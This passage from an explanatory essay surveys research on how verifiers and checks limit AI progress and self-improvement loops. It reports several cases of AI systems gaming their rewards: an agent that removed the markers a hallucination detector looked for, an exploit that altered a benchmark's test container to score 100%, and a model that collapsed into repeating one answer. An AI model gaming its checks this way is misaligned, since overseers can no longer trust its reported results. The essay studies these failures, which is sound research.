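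Outside computing, testing an idea can take much longer. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al.), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK in 2026. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. This is consistent with AI speeding up having ideas more than testing them, though a backlog can also grow because of a shortage of money or equipment. The survey measured scientists' impressions of their own work, so it doesn't show how fast AI is improving at science.

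### Data and investment as rival explanations

No published study seems to compare progress across fields while controlling for data, investment and ease of measurement. The closest comparisons each control for only some of these factors.

The amount of training data can't fully explain why models improve faster in some fields, though it is the simplest rival explanation because the internet contains a great deal of code and mathematics. The internet contains much less Lean than ordinary prose, yet models have become good at writing Lean proofs. It also contains plenty of philosophy, but that hasn't made models as good as people at scoring philosophical arguments. The supply of data also depends partly on good checks, because developers with a reliable verifier can use rejection sampling to produce as many correct solutions as their computing budget allows.

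Investment is harder to rule out, because coding tools sell well and AI companies would have reason to work on code even if it were harder to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found that progress had sped up on three: a general capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these three, models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as models that don't. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

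The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It has models write machine-learning code and scores the result by how accurately it classifies data. A computer can calculate that score, which also measures degrees of quality, so WeirdML seems to meet Wei's conditions at least as well as the mathematics tests. Epoch AI suggests that progress didn't speed up because developers haven't trained models for the test's unusual setup, which allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. If the training explanation is right, developers must also use a good check in training for it to speed up progress.

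Trends in time horizons also support a role for investment. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress on easily verified programming tasks, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Training did increase, but without the jump in horizons. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. Progress was faster than before, but much slower than the verifier's rule might have led a reader to expect from so much extra training.

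METR's latest figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so the pace has picked up again. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on an earlier METR update, attributed the faster growth to the rising share of computing power that companies spend on reinforcement learning. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that share was too large to keep rising quickly. In November 2026, growth was still about tenfold a year, the same as when the post appeared. If growth slows in 2027 while the checks stay just as good, that would suggest that rising investment had set the pace.

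Controlling for investment could also hide a real effect. If companies spend more on code because it has tests, the spending is one way good checks speed up progress. If they spend more because code is profitable, the spending is a separate cause. Total spending figures can't distinguish the two cases.

Comparing two tasks within one field removes some of these differences. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Public benchmarks can measure all ten. The agents' best methods reduced the faults better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers did. Like TASTE, this is AI safety research, and the two studies appeared in the same month, but their results look very different.

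The verifier's rule would predict this contrast, but the cause may be having a check available during the task more than having trained on one. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try a method, measure the result and try again, while the model in TASTE had to judge a proposal without seeing any results. Human researchers would also do better if they could run the experiments.

### Progress that nobody can measure

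Progress is also hard to compare across fields, because researchers can document it most easily in fields with good checks. Wei notes that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. A list of benchmarks that AI has solved will therefore consist mostly of checkable tasks, even if models are improving equally fast at other tasks.

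Comparing rates also requires a common scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that stand for the same amount of improvement everywhere. Going from 60% to 70% on a test of research judgment isn't comparable with doubling a time horizon. Epoch AI partly avoids this problem by comparing each measure with its own past, but stretching or compressing a scale can still create or hide an acceleration.

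Even in fields where answers can be checked, models can improve beyond what existing tests can measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. That score leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. Longer tasks would leave more room, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. So a field may appear to stop improving because nobody has paid for a harder test.

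### Transfer from checkable tasks

A model trained on code and mathematics may also get better at work that nobody can check automatically. If this transfer were strong enough, good checks in a few fields would speed up progress in every field, and differences in how easily work can be checked would explain little about which fields improve fastest.

Reflection AI's model got better at finding information on the web before its training included any search tasks, but the questions in those tasks have definite answers. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a broader test, in which researchers trained an agent called Faraday, based on a Qwen model, to replicate research. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task, and a judge model used it to set the reward. Faraday did better than standard Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks like those in its training, and on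 60% of tasks that applied AI to other sciences, which the researchers had kept out of training.

By this measure, some of Faraday's skill carried over. But the researchers scored both sets of tasks with a rubric-based judge, like the one used in training. An agent that had learned to get high scores from such judges would also improve on both sets, as the medical models in Mahmoud and colleagues' study did. Independent experts would need to grade the science tasks to settle which happened.

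TASTE gives some evidence against strong transfer. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, yet both scored near chance at choosing between proposals. Practice at AI companies also suggests that transfer is limited. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. This division of work could reflect caution as much as the agents' limits, since a company might want people to make those decisions even if a model could make them well.

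METR's finding that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks is the best evidence for transfer, but it doesn't identify the cause. The newer models also had better pretraining, and some may have trained on rewards from model judges. Comparing snapshots from a single training run that used only automatic checks would give a clearer answer, because the snapshots would share the same pretraining and none would have trained on rewards from model judges. Experts could grade research proposals from each snapshot without knowing which one wrote them. Better proposals from the later snapshots would be hard to explain without transfer.

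## How the verifier limits self-improvement

Most of the training runs described so far relied on a check from outside the model, such as maintainers' tests, an answer key or a proof checker. A model that improves itself lacks some of this outside checking, and how much it can improve depends on where new information enters the training loop. In the most closed loops, the model trains on its own judgments. In more open ones, it writes programs and tests, and a computer runs them. An agent can also rewrite its own tools and be scored on a benchmark built by other people.

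### A model that trains on its own verdicts

Song and colleagues ran the closed loop on four Qwen-1.5 models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, a model answered GSM8K questions, reasoned about whether each answer was correct, and trained on the ones it judged correct. The gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for the largest model as for the smallest. When the 7B model judged its answers only by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", the gain disappeared after one round.

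Self-improvement should have some limit, because no new information enters the loop. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it approves all 60 along with 10 of the 40 wrong ones. After one round of training on the approved answers, about 86% of its answers are right. If its mistakes in judging were random, a second round would raise this to 96%. But if it approves the same wrong answers every time, the second round changes nothing, because the only errors left are ones it can't detect.

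The models' answers also became less varied. Over the rounds, the models solved a larger share of questions when allowed a few attempts, but a smaller share when allowed many. Song and colleagues suspect that the models failed to recognise correct answers that they rarely gave. Once filtering has removed such an answer, later rounds are unlikely to bring it back.

Combining different checks helps a little. When Qwen-2 72B kept only answers that passed three checks, the gain from filtering was 3.65 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. But this experiment covered only one round, and all three checks came from the same model.

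### When agreement is the reward

A model can also train by comparing its answers with one another instead of judging each one. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each mathematics question. They treated the most common final answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that agreed with it.

At its best, the model's accuracy on new problems was about double what it had been before training. On two of the three training sets, this method worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

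The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had started to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Because the reward was based on agreement between answers, repeating one answer earned full reward and was easier to learn than solving hard problems.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak. True answers for 1% of the dataset were enough to find it.
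- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. Training was stable, with results similar to the best from the changing labels.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the questions. This delayed the collapse and matched training on true answers for the whole dataset, even when they chose the questions by how often the model agreed with itself.

Stopping training early adds a very small amount of outside information. Fixed labels prevent the model from changing its own training target, but any wrong labels stay wrong. Training on easier questions doesn't require true answers, but the model must eventually move on to learn harder ones.

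Some of the early gains may also have come from learning the answer format rather than from rewarding agreement. In Zhu and Kang's experiments with the same model, rewarding any answer in a box worked about as well as training on wrong answer keys.

Agreement is harder to measure for code, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Running them gives a developer something to compare.

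### Programs and tests from the same model

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, built a loop called Sol-Ver around Llama 3.1 8B. Each round has five steps:

1. The model writes programming problems inspired by snippets of open-source code. The researchers collected 103,280 of these.
2. It writes several programs for each problem.
3. It writes test inputs, then works out the expected output for each one several times and takes a majority vote.
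4. A computer runs the programs on the tests. If at least one program passes every test, the system assumes that both the program and the tests are right.
5. The model trains to write programs and tests like these, and to avoid programs that failed the tests and expected outputs that lost the vote.

The assumption in the fourth step is the weak point. One problem asked for the number of whole minutes in a given number of seconds. In the first round, the model wrote tests that gave the answers as 3 minutes for 3,781 seconds and 5 minutes for 3,901 seconds, when the right answers are 63 and 65. These tests would accept a program that returned only the minutes left over after whole hours, and they would reject a correct program. Training on agreement with these tests would reinforce the mistake and push the model away from the right solution. By the third round, the model's tests had the right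 values.

The untrained model was worse at writing tests than programs. It solved 38.6% of the short Python exercises in MBPP. When it wrote several programs and picked one using its own best tests, it solved only 35.0%. These are the results before training and after three rounds, in percent:

| Measure | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved | 38.6 → 41.0 | 18.2 → 27.2 |
| Expected outputs predicted correctly | 42.7 → 51.8 | 20.1 → 41.5 |
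| Wrong programs that passed the tests | 12.8 → 9.6 | 20.8 → 18.6 |

On LiveCodeBench, 6.6 of the 9 points gained in problems solved came from the first round of fine-tuning, and some of that gain may again come from learning the output format. The model also improved much more at predicting outputs than at catching wrong programs. These skills differ because a test can have the right expected output and still be too easy to expose a bug.

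Lin and colleagues also tried accepting any program that passed at least one test, instead of requiring it to pass every test. This doubled the number of training pairs, but the added pairs were unreliable and lowered the MBPP score from 40.8% to 36.0%.

### Ways to anchor the tests

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of wrong expected outputs by using a known solution during training. The model writes a program and tests for it, sees the results and tries again, for up to three turns. The system runs a test only if the known solution passes it, and rewards the model for the share of its tests that the known solution passes.

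That reward alone would favour trivial tests, since a correct solution passes those too. So the method also gives the test-writing turn credit for any improvement in the next version of the program, and tests that expose a fixable bug earn a higher reward.

Jin and colleagues trained a model on 11,151 contest problems with known solutions, and the share of correct tests rose from about 50% to nearly 88%. On a recent version of LiveCodeBench, without access to known solutions, the model scored 38.7% when allowed 25 turns, compared with 32.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 31.1% for the model before this training. Its revisions repaired 7.5% of the incorrect programs and broke none of the correct ones. But the model did not improve entirely on its own, because its training required known solutions.

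*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) needs no answer key because a code interpreter produces the answers. The model writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. It also earns a reward for each task it proposes, equal to the share of attempts that fail, or 0 if they all fail, so it does best by proposing tasks that are hard but not impossible. This training raised a 7B Qwen coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks by about 10 points, without any human-written problems.

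*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), from Meta, applies self-play to whole software projects. One model both creates and repairs bugs. To create a bug, it breaks a working project and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the original tests pass on the working project and fail on the broken one. To repair the bug, the model gets the broken project and the removed test checks, and must make the original tests pass again. The agent gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and outperformed an agent trained on human-written issues and tests.

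| Method | What the model writes | What decides the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sol-Ver | Problems, programs and tests | Agreement between a program and the tests |
| ReVeal | Programs and tests | A known solution and the problem's own tests |
| Absolute Zero | Small programs and puzzles about them | The output of running the program |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Bugs and repairs | The project as it worked before the bug |

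Running code gives a model reliable outside information about what a program does, but not about what it should do. Absolute Zero trains only on questions about what programs do, and self-play SWE-RL uses people's working code as the standard for correct behavior. Their checks are therefore dependable, but neither method directly teaches a model to work out what a user wants from a vague request. Of the three, only Sol-Ver requires the model to interpret what a program should do, so it can train the model on a misreading of the request.

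### Agents that rewrite their own tools

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and modifies the software around it. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has it read the logs of its failures and edit its own code, then tests the new version on a benchmark. Working versions join the archive, so a change that doesn't help immediately can still lead to a better one later. The score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% through changes such as more precise file-editing tools.

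Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses a similar search to improve individual programs. A model proposes changes, and an automatic evaluator scores each new version. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that loops like these all rely on a verifier that existed before the loop began. This is an advantage as long as the verifier is good, because the agent can't persuade itself that a worse version is better. But if the verifier has a flaw, the loop can optimise the agent to exploit it. One experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine aimed to stop an agent from inventing the results of tools it had never run. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing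 the markers that the detector looked for.

Established benchmarks can also have verifiers that agents can exploit. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a task. The verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent could alter, and relied on the output. A self-modifying agent that found this exploit would get a perfect score, so no later change could raise it.

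The need for an outside verifier also limits which tasks can enter the loop. Most real requests come without a verifier, so a system that learns from them would have to write its own.

### How good model-written verifiers are

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current models can write verifiers. An agent gets the instructions and environment for a task and writes a program that accepts or rejects solutions. The researchers then run that program on solutions the agent hasn't seen, including correct ones that take unusual approaches and wrong ones designed to fool a verifier. The benchmark has 4,993 solutions to 222 tasks, which cover calls to software tools, changes to records such as bookings, and repairs to code.

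Before testing any model, the researchers checked the official verifiers and removed 45 of the 267 tasks because of faults. In 35 of the removed tasks, all from Terminal-Bench, the verifiers counted skipped tests as passes.

The 19 models accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. The benchmark's main score is Youden's J multiplied by 100. These are some of the results:

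| Model | Valid solutions accepted (%) | Invalid solutions rejected (%) | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 0.54 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7 | 82.5 | 0.14 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1 | 89.5 | 0.11 |

Code was harder than average. Across models, the verifiers accepted 79.2% of valid solutions for tool calls but only 40.2% for code repairs.

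The model whose verifiers accept the most valid solutions may not be the best choice for training, because its verifiers may also accept more invalid ones. If 10% of attempts were correct, 58% of the attempts accepted by GPT-6 Astra's verifiers would be correct, compared with 32% for Kimi K3's. These figures could differ for real attempts, because the researchers constructed many of the invalid solutions.

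Most wrongly rejected solutions came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the verifiers did this, and they accounted for 93% to 96% of the false rejections. In reinforcement learning, such a verifier wastes attempts and effectively removes the task from training, but it doesn't teach the model anything wrong.

Yin and colleagues traced some of these failures to rules the agents invented. In a banking task, the verifier had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless query, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. For a bug in Matplotlib, two verifiers rejected changes to a folder that a correct fix could edit.

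Some agents tested their verifiers only on solutions that followed the same invented rules the verifiers checked. Others ran out of test runs and submitted a verifier they had never seen accept a complete solution. Testing on one known correct solution would expose a verifier that rejects everything. Tasks built from merged pull requests come with such a solution, but new user requests do not.

More reasoning effort made little difference. At a high setting, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.5 points with one set of agent software and fell by 1.3 with another. Changing the software had larger effects. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose by 12.2 points when it ran in Claude Code, while all four GPT models did worse in OpenAI's Codex than in the common setup.

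### How much a better procedure helps

Veritas, which appeared in November 2026, is agent software designed for writing verifiers. It adds three things to an existing coding agent called OpenCode:

- A list of the evidence the verifier will receive, such as a database before and after the attempt. If a conversation and the database disagree, the database decides.
- A library of 19,603 rules from fields such as banking and law, which the agent can search for requirements that the task doesn't state.
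- Nine principles for writing checks. For example, a verifier should judge outcomes and not the method, and should use the loosest check that still separates right from wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The researchers counted a missing verdict as wrong. All of these results use the same model, GLM-5.2:

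| Benchmark | OpenCode alone | Best of seven ordinary agents | Veritas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Procedure clearly matters, since ordinary agents using the same model scored anywhere from 0.16 to 0.73 on τ²-bench. Veritas's lead over the best of them is smaller, especially on code, and most of the comparisons rest on one run. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the vendor's own Codex software did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

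More information could make the verifiers worse. Without the nine principles, the evidence list and rule library led the agent to write more checks and reject more correct work, and kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.250. The full system's verifiers were still too strict, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

Zhang and colleagues have not yet used these verifiers in a self-improvement loop. Higher agreement with official verdicts should help, but training would reward solutions that exploit the verifiers' remaining errors. The solutions in these tests did not come from a model trained against the verifiers.

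### Whether training adds new abilities

Even a perfect verifier can reward only what the model produces. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this confines models to what they could already do. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and then solved more problems. The researchers conclude that RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more likely and can lose some rare ones. Song and colleagues saw a similar loss in models trained on their own faulty verdicts, but bad self-judgment can't explain the loss in Yue and colleagues' models, which were trained on verifiable rewards.

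Rad and colleagues' equations fit this view, since training on a task can't raise the share of right attempts if that share is exactly zero. But a language model gives almost any program some tiny probability, so the practical barrier is making enough attempts to find a success. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 128 attempts have about a 1% chance of including a success, while a training run with 100,000 attempts would include about ten. A solution that looks new in an evaluation may therefore have been possible before training. The equations also treat each task separately, whereas a skill learned on one task can make success possible on another.

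*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reports evidence that training can give a model new abilities. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every sampled attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. Where the original was already strong, training sometimes narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found.

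In a more controlled experiment, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) taught a model invented text operations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model got better at combining more than two, which it had not practised. Combining known skills in new ways is arguably a new ability.

ReVeal also solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts from 1 to 128. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat the base model only with fewer than 32 attempts. But each ReVeal attempt could include up to ten rounds of writing, testing and revising, so part of its lead probably comes from extra computation and feedback from running tests.

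These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Short training on problems the model can sometimes solve mostly makes it more reliable. Longer training on varied tasks can enable it to solve new problems, provided that some of its attempts succeed during training. The choice of tasks therefore matters as much as the verifier's accuracy, which is why Absolute Zero rewards the model for proposing tasks that it can solve only some of the time.

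### Whether the verifier has to improve too

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team mainly argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so the verifier must improve alongside it. There is good evidence that a fixed verifier can become less effective. The team's static judge of web pages rewarded longer and longer code, and its unmonitored coding agent took more shortcuts late in training. Zhou and colleagues also found that stronger models make errors that are harder to catch.

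The thesis that the verifier limits self-improvement applies best to verifiers that only approximate what people want, which includes most of those used for coding agents. It applies less well to exact verifiers. Multiplying two primes remains a perfect check of a factorisation however capable the model becomes, and Lean's kernel doesn't need to become more sophisticated as proofs get harder. In such fields, developers mainly need new problems.

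The team also hasn't tested the central claim directly. The experiment compared a run whose monitor gained new patterns during training with an unmonitored run. A third run with a fixed monitor would have shown how much the updates contributed. The team lists as future work a loop in which an evaluating agent and a generator improve together.

A self-improvement loop that updates its verifier would also need a definition of a better verifier. In a comparison of models as judges of whole software projects, Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best project 67.3% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 54.5%. Yet the projects DeepSeek approved had a slightly higher average test score than those Qwen approved (0.611 versus 0.595). Picking the best of several attempts needs accurate rankings, while filtering training data mostly needs few false acceptances, so an update could improve a judge for one purpose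 and not the other.

Models can already help improve a verifier. In the Qwen Team's system, a reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts. Veritas went through 32 rounds of edits proposed by a model or the researchers, and an edit was kept only if it improved Veritas's agreement with official verdicts on separate tasks. Only four edits passed, and without the official verdicts there would have been no way to distinguish them from the other 28.

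The other successful methods have a similar anchor. ReVeal checks its tests against known solutions. In *Soft-SVeRL*, a model that judged its own answers became too lenient and got worse, until Dash and colleagues added judgments with known answers. A loop can run without people for a long time if a computer can supply the anchor, as in Absolute Zero. If the goal is to satisfy users or maintainers, they have to keep providing some information about what they want, though perhaps only for a small sample of the work.

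Chen and colleagues' automated researchers show how much agents can do once there is a way to measure progress. They used public benchmarks for ten language-model faults that people had chosen. Faults that nobody can measure yet would require new tests. Agents could write these tests, but somebody would need examples known to have the fault, and examples known not to, before trusting the scores.
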